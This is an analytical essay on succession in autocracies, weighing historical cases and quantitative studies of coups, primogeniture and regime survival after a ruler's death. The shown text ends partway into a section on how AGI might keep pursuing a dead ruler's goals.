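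Meisler (1987) reports in *Tunisia Calm as Bourguiba Is Replaced* that troops surrounded the presidential palace after midnight on 7 November. At 6 a.m. a medical commission reported that Bourguiba's health no longer allowed him to do his job, and half an hour later Ben Ali announced that he was taking over. Parliament swore him in within hours. The constitution had no rule for determining incapacity, so Ben Ali had picked the doctors himself.

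Seven doctors by Meisler's count, or six by the CIA's, declared Bourguiba unfit to govern without giving details of his illness. According to the CIA, some were his own physicians, which made the finding more credible. But according to later Tunisian accounts, the doctors signed it at the interior ministry without examining him that night. They may have been right about his condition, since several observers at the time thought he could no longer govern, but the procedure would have worked just as well against a healthy president.

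A medical justification lets a founder's circle remove him without calling him a criminal. *Tunisia* (Ben Ali, 1987), the text of Ben Ali's announcement, begins by praising Bourguiba's sacrifices for the country, but television that evening hardly mentioned what Bourguiba had done. The new government moved him to a villa, and he lived under guard until his death in 2000. It briefly detained his son and dropped two of his closest associates, but kept most of the cabinet, including the main economic ministers. Ben Ali promoted several senior officers and gave the interior ministry to an army general.

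Bourguiba's reputation suffered after his removal, but Ben Ali kept his pro-Western foreign policy and his hostility to political Islam. Ben Ali also promised to end presidencies for life, but he ruled for 23 years. MERIP's *Authoritarianism and Civil Society in Tunisia* (1997) describes a widely believed rumour, ten years into his rule, that the government wanted to take away some opponents' citizenship.

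### Mugabe and the generals

Mugabe had governed Zimbabwe since independence in 1980. In September 2015 he opened parliament by reading a speech he had given a month earlier, without noticing. His wife, Grace, wanted to succeed him, and a faction of younger politicians in the ruling party, ZANU-PF, backed her. Most of the generals supported Mnangagwa, a vice-president. They had fought in the war of independence in the 1970s and thought only veterans should lead the country.

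The generals also feared prison. Tendi's military sources expected Mugabe to use the police to arrest them for corruption, and one recalled that officers were carrying assault rifles in their cars two weeks before the coup. On 6 November 2017 Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa, who fled. The police then tried to arrest the armed forces' commander, Constantino Chiwenga, at the airport on his return from China. Dzirutwe, Brock and Cropley describe in *The Inside Story of Mugabe's Downfall* how a squad of about 100 police and intelligence agents backed down before several hundred of Chiwenga's men, some dressed as baggage handlers.

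Accounts differ on what set off the coup. News24's *Zim coup one way or another Mugabe must go* (2017) reports that the plotters had planned it for December and brought it forward when Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa. Tendi thinks the generals were still willing to talk, and acted because Mugabe refused to see them on 13 November. Dzirutwe and colleagues, citing an official who was present, report that the meeting took place, but that Mugabe gave only a lukewarm answer when the generals asked him not to purge them. Whether or not they met him, the generals got no promise that they were safe.

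On the night of 14 November a few hundred soldiers put Mugabe under house arrest, took over the state broadcaster, seized a police armoury and began disarming intelligence officers. A general announced on television that this was not a military takeover and that the army was only after criminals around the president. The army had a practical reason to deny a coup, because the African Union can suspend or sanction governments that take power in one.

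This gave Mugabe something to bargain with. According to Dzirutwe and colleagues, he told Chiwenga on 16 November to bring him the constitution, which made the president commander-in-chief. He evidently still understood his position, though he may have been forgetful. The generals let him preside at a university graduation the next day to keep up the appearance of civilian rule. On 18 November war veterans organised a huge march against him in the capital. ZANU-PF then dismissed him as its leader, and he resigned on 21 November, after parliament began to impeach him.

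Tendi uses the coup to challenge the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup back whichever side they expect to win, whatever their political beliefs. On 13 November Chiwenga told a meeting of commanders that the legacy of the liberation war was in danger, and they shouted their agreement. The army commander, Philip Sibanda, attended although he was not close to Chiwenga and had fought in a rival liberation army, so shared beliefs probably mattered. But according to an officer who described the meeting, Chiwenga also said that an attack on one of them would be an attack on them all. Making this promise in front of everyone would help frightened officers coordinate even if they did not care about the war.

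Mugabe obtained good terms. DW's *Mugabe granted immunity, won't be prosecuted* (2017) reports that he and his wife, Grace, could stay in the country without facing prosecution. A party official quoted in The Irish Times' *Mugabe ‘to receive $10m payoff and immunity from prosecution’* said he would receive at least $10 million and a guarantee for the family's businesses. Grace's allies fared much worse. Soldiers beat the finance minister, Ignatius Chombo, and held him for more than a week. He then went on trial for corruption.

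ZANU-PF still governs, but its succession remains unsettled. The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa defends Zimbabwe’s term extension* (2026) explains that a law of July 2026 extended Mnangagwa's term to 2030 and gave parliament the power to choose future presidents. In October Chiwenga, now first vice-president, reminded a party conference how Mnangagwa had come to power and asked whether they were repeating the same mistakes.

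### Salazar's imaginary government

António de Oliveira Salazar had been prime minister of Portugal since 1932 and had written the dictatorship's constitution to suit himself. In August 1968 he fell and hit his head, reportedly when a deckchair collapsed. Surgeons operated on him in September, but a severe stroke then put him in a coma. His nominal superior, President Américo Tomás, was an admiral who had deferred to him for ten years. Tomás had the constitutional power to dismiss him, so Salazar's colleagues did not need a coup or a specially chosen commission of doctors. Tomás waited until the doctors saw almost no hope of recovery, consulted senior figures and appointed Caetano, a law professor and former minister. The generals reportedly accepted Caetano on condition that he kept fighting for Portugal's African colonies.

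Salazar then unexpectedly regained consciousness. Nobody wanted to tell him that he had lost his job, so he stayed in the official residence, and ministers reportedly came to discuss business as if he were still in charge. In 1969 he told a French journalist that Caetano was able but unwilling to join the government. It is unclear whether he believed everything he was told. He died in July 1970.

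The pretence was harmless because Salazar no longer controlled anything. He had also never married, so no family faction could fight for its position. Caetano relaxed censorship a little but kept up the colonial wars, the part of Salazar's policy that mattered most to Tomás and the generals. In April 1974 junior officers who were tired of those wars overthrew Caetano, so continuing Salazar's policy probably helped to destroy the regime Salazar had founded.

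### Retiring but keeping some power

Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's president since independence in 1960, resigned in November 1982. He said little about his reasons, but French doctors had reportedly told him he needed rest. His prime minister, Biya, became president under the constitution, while Ahidjo remained head of the only legal party. Ahidjo soon seemed well enough to govern, and his supporters suspected that someone had exaggerated his illness to get rid of him.

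Ahidjo argued that the party should set policy and the government should carry it out, which would have put him, as party leader, above Biya. In June 1983 Biya changed the cabinet without Ahidjo's approval. That August Biya announced that he had uncovered a plot, and he dismissed the prime minister and the defence minister, both northerners like Ahidjo. Ahidjo resigned the party leadership from abroad. In early 1984 a court sentenced him to death in his absence, but Biya commuted the sentence. In April members of the presidential guard, many of them northerners, tried to overthrow Biya. Loyal troops defeated them in a few days, and hundreds of people may have died. Ahidjo denied organising the revolt and died in exile in 1989. Biya kept the centralised presidency that Ahidjo had built, but put his own supporters in charge of it.

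Nursultan Nazarbayev prepared his retirement more carefully. He kept the chairmanship of Kazakhstan's Security Council, the leadership of the ruling party, and a special legal status with immunity from prosecution. His daughter Dariga became speaker of the Senate, next in line for the presidency. But his successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, removed her in May 2020, then used the protests of January 2022 to remove Nazarbayev from the council. Many protesters were shouting "Old man, out!", so Tokayev could present Nazarbayev's removal as a concession.

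More than 200 people died in that month's unrest. In the following months, Nazarbayev lost the party leadership and his constitutional privileges, several relatives lost senior business posts, and a nephew went to prison. Nazarbayev himself stayed free, and Tokayev kept much of his predecessor's programme, including a strong presidency and good relations with Russia, China and the West. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that before the unrest, many observers thought Putin might copy Nazarbayev's arrangement.

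Under such arrangements, the new president usually gets the power to appoint people, while the founder keeps a title and old loyalties. The founder grows weaker with each official the president replaces, and he has fewer years left in which to reward anyone. Officials who dislike a decision can still appeal to the founder, as Ahidjo's did, so the president has a reason to end the arrangement early. The same happened in Angola, where José Eduardo dos Santos gave up the presidency in 2017 but kept the party leadership. His successor took over the party within a year and pursued dos Santos's children for corruption.

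Some rulers have also retired successfully. Léopold Senghor, Senegal's first president, resigned at 74 on the last day of 1980, handed power to the prime minister he had trained, gave up the party leadership and spent much of his retirement in France. Boris Yeltsin resigned in 1999 with serious heart trouble, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, immediately granted him immunity. Neither kept an office from which he could obstruct his successor.

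Some founders have successfully kept some power after stepping down. Nyerere remained head of Tanzania's ruling party for five years after leaving the presidency. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, stepped down in 1990 but sat in the cabinet until 2011, and his son became prime minister in 2004. Both men had strong parties, and neither man's successor had to destroy him to govern. So the failures in Cameroon, Kazakhstan and Angola do not prove that retained powers always fail, and a handful of well-known cases cannot give a reliable failure rate.

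### Why some removals were bloodless

Tunisia's takeover appears to have killed nobody. Zimbabwe's was less peaceful than its leaders claimed, because soldiers killed at least one intelligence officer and tortured others. Even so, both takeovers killed far fewer people than the quarrels that followed the voluntary retirements in Cameroon and Kazakhstan. The comparison is a little unfair to Nazarbayev, because the protests in Kazakhstan began over fuel prices.

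In Tunisia and Zimbabwe the plotters controlled the main armed forces before the ruler's supporters could organise. Those supporters also had little to gain by fighting for him. Anyone who rescued Bourguiba or Mugabe would have risked his life for a patron who might die within a year or two. Most officials could expect to keep their jobs under the new president, who came from the same party, and the founder himself could expect to live in comfort. The politicians around Grace Mugabe had much more to lose, but they had no troops.

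Biya, now 93, has governed Cameroon for 44 years and faces a choice similar to Ahidjo's. A constitutional amendment of April 2026 lets him appoint a vice-president who would succeed him if he died, resigned or became permanently incapacitated. EconoTimes' *Cameroon’s Law Gives Biya Choice Over Vice President and Succession* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council would have to certify the incapacity, and that Biya can dismiss the vice-president at any time. Ndocki (2026), in *Cameroun*, argues that Biya has set a trap for himself, because a vice-president could start the proceedings to declare him unfit. allAfrica's *Cameroun* (2026) reports that the post was still empty on 6 November.

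## Do fixed succession rules keep rulers in power?

Tullock thought a ruler was safest if his eldest son inherited automatically, a rule called primogeniture, but hardly anyone tested the idea before Kokkonen and Sundell. They collected data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and compared primogeniture with two other rules. Under election, leading nobles chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, common in Slavic states such as Poland and Kiev, the ruler's eldest brother inherited. Kokkonen and Sundell count a monarch as overthrown if people inside the state murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

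| Rule | Monarchs | Overthrown | Average reign (years) | Average age at accession | Average age gap to successor (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 30.4 | 15.3 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 35.3 | 9.6 |

These figures amount to about six overthrows per hundred years of rule under agnatic seniority, four under election and fewer than one under primogeniture. Overthrow rates show more reliably than reign lengths whether a rule keeps rulers in power, because a king who takes the throne at 26 will usually reign longer than one who takes it at 35, whatever the rule.

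Primogeniture spread over several centuries, so its kings might have been safer only because European politics was calming down. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore adjusted for the date when they estimated each succession rule's effect on a monarch's hazard, the chance that he loses power in a given year if he still holds it when the year begins. With that adjustment alone, the hazard under primogeniture was 0.25 times that under election. It was 0.37 times as high when they also adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

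For example, an elected king with a 4 percent risk of being overthrown each year would have about a 44 percent chance of lasting twenty years, provided he did not die of something else first. If his yearly risk were 0.37 times as high, his chance would be about 74 percent.

### Did the rule make kings safe?

Perhaps the kings who could impose primogeniture were strong ones who would have been safer anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell's best test of this compares each state only with itself, so it relies on the 12 states that changed their rule. In these states, the hazard of being deposed was 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. It was highest under agnatic seniority, more than twice as high as under election. They conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of about his own age.

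In the comparison across states, monarchs with a parliament had half the risk of losing power, but this difference disappears when each state is compared with itself over time. Primogeniture does much better in that second comparison, which strengthens the evidence that it kept monarchs in power. Even so, a dynasty could have grown stronger and adopted the rule along the way.

The study also makes primogeniture look better than it was by counting a succession law only if at least one succession followed it and the new ruler lasted a year. Suppose an elected king decrees that his son will inherit, and the king's brother then overthrows him. The study ignores the decree and records an overthrow under election, although primogeniture has just failed. This probably affects only a few reigns around each change of law. Kokkonen and Sundell got similar results when they used long periods in which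 eldest sons inherited in practice, but a long run of sons inheriting is a sign that few kings were being overthrown.

Some states enter the data only when reliable records begin, so kingdoms that collapsed early may be missing. We do not know what succession rules those kingdoms had, so it is hard to tell which way their absence biases the result.

Civil wars can also cause successions, since wars kill kings. To avoid this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, studied monarchs who died naturally, using data covering 28 states over 800 years. A brewing revolt is unlikely to cause a natural death, so a rise in civil wars afterwards is good evidence that the succession caused them. They found a substantial rise, which was smaller under primogeniture. Natural deaths make the timing of a succession close to random, but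 not the choice of succession rule, so this is stronger evidence that successions raise the risk of civil war than that primogeniture reduces that risk.

According to Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, Acharya and Lee found in 2019 that European states with more male heirs available had fewer succession disputes and built stronger administrations. This evidence is useful because a king could decree primogeniture, but whether he had a son depended partly on luck. The comparison is imperfect because a king who stayed on the throne longer also had more time to father a son.

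Kokkonen and Sundell returned to the question in *The Politics of Succession* (2022), written with Jørgen Møller. Their summary, *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, reports that in 27 monarchies primogeniture was associated with fewer coups, fewer civil wars at successions and longer-lasting dynasties. They think the Catholic Church made the rule easier to adopt by limiting kings to one wife at a time, which reduced the number of possible heirs. But monogamy could account for some of the benefit, because having fewer half-brothers with ambitious mothers might have made successions calmer under any rule.

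### Outside Europe

China's emperors could have many wives and often chose an heir from among their sons. Smith cites the political scientist Yuhua Wang, who found that Chinese emperors had longer and safer reigns than European rulers because they had more sons to choose from. Zhou found that crown princes with many brothers clashed with the emperor more often. Both findings can be true, because an emperor with many sons could more easily replace an heir he distrusted.

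Long reigns may also have had less to do with succession than with weak opponents. Wang (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, links long reigns to a weaker state. A capable and united elite could overthrow the emperor who had allowed it to form.

*Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* summarises a 2026 study by Chen and Lin, which found that the rates at which rulers were murdered in China and Europe converged after about 700 and then fell together, almost to zero by 1800. If so, strict primogeniture cannot have been necessary for the decline. A looser custom of passing the whole realm to one son might still explain it, since China's native dynasties also followed that custom. The Chinese figures cover 341 emperors of the mainstream dynasties and leave out many minor rulers, who were probably in more danger.

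Smith examines the looser custom, in which one son inherited everything, across more than 300 dynasties in Europe and Asia between 1000 and 1799. Rulers reigned for an average of just over 15 years under this custom and about 6 years without it. But the custom declined permanently in northern India, where it had been common in 1000, as mounted archers and other cavalry from Inner Asia conquered the region.

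Smith argues that these armies needed a proven commander because their horsemen could easily leave a leader who stopped winning, so a rule that might put a boy in charge was a serious handicap. He scores each dynasty's reliance on such cavalry as none, partial or full, and finds that each step up made father-to-son succession about 30 percentage points less likely. This supports part of Fletcher's account of the Mongols by giving a reason why steppe peoples would tolerate fights over the throne.

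Geography weakens Kokkonen and Sundell's suggestion that the stability primogeniture brought helped states survive. Of the 19 states in their data that had primogeniture throughout, only Mallorca fell to a conqueror, while invaders conquered nine of the 11 that never adopted it. The nine include Kiev, which the Mongols took, and Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine Empire, which the Ottomans took. Portugal and Savoy were far from those armies and might have survived under any succession rule.

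### What primogeniture costs

Primogeniture takes no account of ability. The economist Mancur Olson thought there was almost no chance that a king's son would be the best person for the job. Kokkonen and Sundell find some sign that this hurt states with primogeniture, which lost more monarchs to foreign enemies in the eleventh and twelfth centuries than other states did. Their estimates suggest that the rule raised this risk at first and lowered it only after 200 to 300 years. Nobles who expected to fight a war in the next decade had good reason to prefer an experienced adult.

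Some heirs were children. Henry III of England was nine when his father, King John, died in 1216. His regent, William Marshal, was in his seventies and had to fight a civil war in which the heir to the French throne tried to take England. According to OUPblog, the regency also had to make a series of political concessions, including repeated confirmations of Magna Carta.

The statistics on overthrown monarchs partly hide this drawback. Kokkonen and Sundell treat a child king as the ruler and his regent as a servant, so if one regent violently replaced another, they count the king's reign as continuing. A founder who cares only about keeping his family on the throne might accept this, but the officials who served the losing regent would still face instability.

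Primogeniture also works badly when there is no son. Even in states that had the rule, a son succeeded only 56 percent of monarchs. *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* explains that without a son, distant relatives and heirs through the female line made competing claims, which often led to conflicts that destroyed existing institutions. France's Capetian kings passed the throne from father to son for about 300 years, until their direct male line ended in 1328. The Hundred Years' War began nine years later, over whether a claim to the French throne could pass through a woman.

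### Vice presidents and coups

Most modern autocracies are republics, where a succession rule usually names an office, such as the vice presidency. In *Countering Coups*, Frantz and Stein (2017) find that dictators face fewer coup attempts where such rules exist. They argue that the rules make plotting harder because ambitious officials may gain more by waiting. In Lee's account of their argument, an official who betrays a plot can also hope to move up the line of succession.

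Dictators who are already safe may be the ones who adopt succession rules. Frantz and Stein try to account for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a country has succession rules but should have no other effect on coups. The method is sensible, but nobody can fully check that assumption.

Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, finds that when rulers of African autocracies left office, power was more likely to change hands peacefully if the constitution named the vice president as successor. Meng thinks this works because a vice president already controls money and jobs, which discourages rivals from challenging him. Naming someone without a power base is ineffective. For example, the chairman of Uzbekistan's Senate had a constitutional claim to succeed in 2016 but did not take power.

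An earlier version of the paper, *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* (2017), covered 47 African countries from 1960 to 2005. Regimes with written rules and a clear successor were more likely to go through several changes of leader, whether or not they had a long-standing ruling party. But a regime that survives for decades has more time both to write rules and to change leaders, so its survival could explain some of this link. A peaceful handover also may not settle the struggle, as in Cameroon, where the fighting came less than two years after Biya took over.

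*Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman 2023) challenges these studies most directly. If dictators adopt succession rules for protection, as Meng argues, those in the most danger should be the most eager to adopt them. Sharman tested this on 2,400 country-years from 103 countries. He estimated each year's coup risk with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Autocracies were less likely to have a vice president when the risk was high. Sharman concludes that secure rulers appoint successors because they can do so safely, and that the apparent protection against coups may be spurious.

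The same pattern would appear if vice presidents did prevent coups, because countries that had them would then have a lower risk. So Sharman's result does not refute Frantz and Stein, but it does show that a simple comparison of countries with and without rules is weak evidence. Sharman also notes that in Meng's earlier work, founding presidents and other strong leaders tended to be less likely to have successors, though the result varied with the measure of strength. Simple comparisons would understate the benefit of succession rules if strong rulers avoid them, and overstate it if Sharman is right.

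I would put more trust in the European evidence, which includes states that changed their rules and covers far more reigns under each.

### Sons in republics

Republics rarely pass power from father to son. Lee finds hereditary succession arrangements in only about 3 percent of cases between 1966 and 2023. In a 2007 article, the political scientist Jason Brownlee studied when such transfers happen. As Kokkonen and Sundell summarise it, hereditary transfers are unlikely where the ruling party is older than the ruler, because the party already has a way to choose leaders. Where the ruler came first and nobody has tested another method, the elite may accept his son to avoid an open struggle for power. This would make founders more likely than later rulers to pass power to their sons. Brownlee was explaining why hereditary succession occurs, so his argument does not show whether the sons were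 any safer.

Hosni Mubarak, who had inherited Egypt's ruling party from Sadat, groomed a son for power but failed to install him. So did Muammar Gaddafi, who created his own regime in Libya. According to OUPblog, this kind of succession is difficult to arrange because people no longer see dynasties as the natural form of government. A president who claims to rule for the people cannot easily announce that the office belongs to his family. North Korea's Kim Jong-il did pass power to his son, but according to Lee, he kept the son's name from the public until the year before his own death.

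Even kings often prefer to keep some choice of successor. Kokkonen and Sundell studied nine absolute monarchies in the Muslim world up to 2010. Only Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco had primogeniture, and the elite overthrew none of their 11 monarchs. In the other six countries, relatives or other members of the elite removed 11 of 33 monarchs. This matches the European pattern, but three countries are too few to separate the effect of primogeniture from that of their other characteristics.

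When the heir is fixed, everyone else also knows that they will not inherit. Mexico's ruling party avoided this with a rule that fixed the date of the succession but left the choice open. Sharman credits the rule with 11 peaceful transfers between 1934 and 2000. Each president picked his successor from the cabinet near the end of a six-year term. Until then he let three or four ministers appear to be in the running, and he announced his choice to the party as late as possible so that the losers had no time to organise. A founder who wants to rule for life could not use this system, because it would remove him too after six years.

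## Is a ruler's death the most dangerous moment for a regime?

Succession rules matter most if a ruler's death puts his regime in real danger, and observers often assume that it does. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, tested this assumption with their study of 79 natural deaths in office. In a summary of their results, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, they compare these deaths with all the other ways in which autocrats lost power, such as coups, revolts and term limits:

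| | After a natural death | After any other exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regime intact the next year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact after five years | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |
| Collapses that led to a new autocracy | 70% | 54% |
| Collapses that led to democracy | 30% | 46% |
| Leader's average time in office | 16 years | 7 years |

About 69 of the 79 regimes survived into the next year, and about 60 lasted five years. Of the ten or so that fell before then, about seven gave way to a new autocracy and three to a democracy. Only about 4 percent of the deaths led to democracy within a year, compared with about 26 percent of other exits from office.

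Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, a reprint of an earlier article by the same two researchers, gives a regime survival rate of 92 percent for 79 rulers' deaths up to 2014. That would mean about four more regimes survived, so the result depends somewhat on how the researchers classify a few cases.

It can be difficult to decide whether a regime has ended. President René Barrientos of Bolivia died in a helicopter crash in 1969, and the army's commander, Alfredo Ovando, then seized power from Barrientos's constitutional successor, a civilian. Geddes and colleagues count this as the end of a regime because a junta of senior officers replaced Barrientos's alliance of populist soldiers and civilian groups. Bolivia would appear to have had a single military regime from 1964 to 1979 in a dataset that records only whether a country's leaders had ever been soldiers.

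### What the comparison leaves out

A successful revolt often ends the regime along with the ruler, because the protesters wanted both gone. A coup by a rival faction may do the same. Regimes therefore fall more often after revolts and coups than after a ruler's natural death, but this is because the conflict that removed the ruler also threatened the regime, rather than because of how the ruler left.

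Leaders who died in office had also ruled more than twice as long as the others. To last 16 years, a ruler usually has to defeat or buy off his rivals and gather supporters who benefit from the regime. When he dies, those supporters are still in place and have a lot to lose. Frantz explains in an interview, *A very grim portrait* (Lyutova 2023), that they would be unlikely to find a job under a new regime, especially if the old one was very personal. They therefore tend to rally around one successor, even if they would each have preferred a different one.

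Long rule cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among non-monarchs who had ruled for at least 20 years, the regime survived into the year after the leader's exit only 45 percent of the time. Of every 100 such leaders, 31 died in office. If the regime survived all 31 deaths, it survived only 14 of the other 69 exits, or about one in five. A long-serving ruler's regime would therefore have been quite likely to fall if he left in some other way. It seems to matter more that a ruler who dies in office has not first lost power to a coup or a revolt.

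### A fairer test

A better comparison would be between a ruler's death and an ordinary year in a similar regime, when the ruler stays alive and in power. The published figures allow a rough version. Geddes and colleagues record 280 autocratic regimes over 4,587 country-years, one for each year a country was an autocracy. Some regimes were still in power when the data ended, so the average chance of collapse was at most 280/4,587, or 6.1 percent a year. After a ruler's natural death, 13 percent of regimes had fallen by the next year, about twice that percentage.

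Of the 79 regimes, about ten had fallen by the year after the ruler's death. About nine of the remaining 69 fell over the following four years, or a little over 3 percent a year. By this measure, the risk just after a death was nearly four times as high as it was later.

These are rough estimates. "The next year" may cover more than twelve months, which would exaggerate the early risk, and the weakest regimes probably fell first, which would make the later years look safer. But 6.1 percent is probably too high a baseline for regimes whose rulers had lasted 16 years on average. At that rate, 27 percent of regimes would fall within five years even if no ruler died, slightly more than the 24 percent that fell after a death. So the period after a ruler's natural death does seem dangerous for a regime, but the danger is fairly short and most regimes survive it.

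Collapse is more likely when a regime depends on one man, as a founding ruler's does. When the leader died, 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6 percent of those with strong institutions. If these two groups include all 79 deaths, then about 35 of the regimes were highly personalised, and they accounted for about eight of the ten early collapses. Geddes and colleagues find that half of all personalist and military regimes last no more than eight years, which is equivalent to a steady risk of about 8 percent a year. A death therefore seems to make collapse two to three times as likely as usual for a personalised regime.

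Recent protests or coups also make a collapse more likely. Guinea had both when its second president, Lansana Conté, died in December 2008. His forces had fired on protesters the year before, killing at least 30. Soldiers announced a coup within hours of his death, much as Conté and other officers had seized power after Sékou Touré died.

### Do ruling parties outlast their founders?

Meng's *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (2019) seems to contradict the finding that regimes usually survive. In a global sample of dictatorships from 1946 to 2008, she finds that most ruling parties could not survive the death or departure of their founding leader. This was true even of many that other researchers had classed as leading single-party regimes.

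Much of the conflict between these findings arises because Meng's result covers departures, not just deaths. It includes founders who lost power in coups and revolts, after which few regimes survive anyway. If a quarter of founders died naturally in office, the rest left in other ways, and their regimes survived at the rates Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found, then 0.25 × 76 + 0.75 × 32 = 43 percent would last five years. Most founders' regimes would fall within that time, even though about three-quarters of those whose founder died naturally in office would survive.

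The 79 deaths also include leaders who were not founders. The Soviet regime, which had already outlived Lenin and Stalin, survived the deaths of Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko between 1982 and 1985.

A party can also disappear while the regime survives. A new ruler may neglect his predecessor's party, or replace it with his own, while keeping the same generals and officials. Such a case could count toward both Meng's finding and the high survival rate of regimes.

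*The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers all ruling parties from 1940 to 2015, supports the more common view that parties stabilise autocracies. It also shows that most of these parties were not created by a sitting dictator. This may matter because a party that had to win power first must have had some reason to hold together before its leader had government jobs to hand out. A party that a president sets up while in office may have no reason to exist beyond those jobs.

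Nobody can apply Meng's test until the founder has gone. Until then, a party that only he holds together may look much like a strong one, as Guinea's ruling party looked much like Tanzania's.

### When someone kills the ruler

The 79 cases exclude assassinations, which are harder to study because rulers whom people try to kill are often in trouble already. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, addresses this problem by comparing assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, from 1875 to 2004. Once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar.

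Jones and Olken found that a move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attempt to assassinate an autocrat than after a failed one. They found no comparable change when the target was a democratic leader. Assassinations also seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way.

The 13 points are the difference between successful and failed assassination attempts, so the killing may not account for all of them. A ruler who survives an attempt may respond with repression, which would make democracy less likely after failed attempts. But the result suggests that an autocrat's death can matter more when he has violent opponents than when he dies naturally with his supporters in control.

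Even so, most assassinations of autocrats do not bring democracy. Egypt's regime survived the killing of Sadat in 1981. Iran's has so far survived the killing of Ali Khamenei, although foreign enemies carried it out during a war, which gave the elite another reason to stay united. The outcome also depends on who the killer is, since a member of the ruling coalition may be acting as part of a coup and have a successor ready.

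### Other ways a succession can go wrong

A regime can survive its ruler's death and still go through a civil war. Kokkonen and Sundell's work on European monarchs is the best evidence that natural deaths raise this risk, but it stops in 1800. For modern autocracies, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count coups and mass protests, and find that both are much less common after a natural death than when a ruler leaves office in other ways. Coups followed 6 percent of the 79 natural deaths, or about five.

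The effects can also take longer to appear. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who had led Ivory Coast since independence, died in 1993. Soldiers overthrew his successor in 1999, and a civil war began nine years after his death. According to Madan, a rise in Ivoirian nationalism after Houphouët-Boigny died helped to cause the war. A study that follows regimes for five years would therefore count Ivory Coast as a success. It is hard to say how long a study should follow a regime, because over a longer period, more things other than the ruler's death could cause a collapse.

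The survival figures also do not show what happened to the ruler's family. Sons succeeded their fathers in Syria in 2000, Azerbaijan in 2003 and Togo in 2005, but hereditary succession is rare outside monarchies. Most ruling families therefore lose the highest office when the ruler dies or retires, even if they keep their money and some influence. The fate of rulers who leave office alive gives some idea of what a family might fear. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of the leaders who lost power in personalist dictatorships went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37 percent in regimes led by a dominant party.

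Policy can change a lot while the regime stays in place, as it did after Mao. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially if he ruled for 20 years or more. They suggest this may be a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign. It rises most under rulers who go on to die in office. Frantz also told Lyutova that things can get worse, citing Kim Jong-un's purges in North Korea after his father's death.

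A predecessor's officials may block a successor who wants to change policy. Bashar al-Assad released political prisoners and allowed more press freedom soon after he inherited power in Syria, but according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, influential men from his father's regime blocked further reform. It is difficult to know how far he would have gone without them, and he later proved very willing to use force to keep power.

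Jones and Olken found broader evidence of change in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), a study of leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth shifted noticeably after autocrats died, sometimes up and sometimes down, but not after democratic leaders died. An autocrat's supporters may be able to keep his regime going without him, but they evidently govern differently.

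## Could AI keep pursuing a ruler's goals after death?

Stalin's and Mao's heirs kept their parties in power but abandoned much of what the two men had wanted. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both regimes were totalitarian, meaning they tried to control nearly every part of people's lives, and both softened within a few decades.

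In *What the Future Holds*, his own summary of the argument, Caplan calls succession the key to how long such a regime lasts. The regime needs new leaders who still believe in it, but to keep up with freer countries, it must expose them to foreign influences that weaken their faith. Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technology would be anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the most dangerous political change would be a move towards world government.

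*The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* also argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, so a country's prospects are bleak until the founding generation dies off. Caplan thinks China was amazingly lucky to get Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic. Luck may have mattered less, since Hua, Mao's chosen successor, was already moving in much the same direction. North Korea is a harder case for Caplan, because the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without softening much, despite having a much richer South Korea next door.

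If Caplan is mostly right, an AI that kept pursuing a founder's goals after the founder's death would remove one of the main ways the worst regimes have improved.

### How goals could outlast their owner

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it possible to build a machine that keeps pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler's death. Lock-in means that some feature of society, such as whose goals it serves, becomes very unlikely to change. By their definition, a feature is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a realistic chance afterwards.

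To keep pursuing a ruler's goals after his death, an AI would first need a detailed record of them. A written will cannot settle questions its author never considered, just as nobody can ask the Bible's writers about modern technology. An AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with a ruler and keep a huge record of his life, then use both to predict his answers after he died. A working computer copy of his brain would preserve even more, but Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before this is possible.

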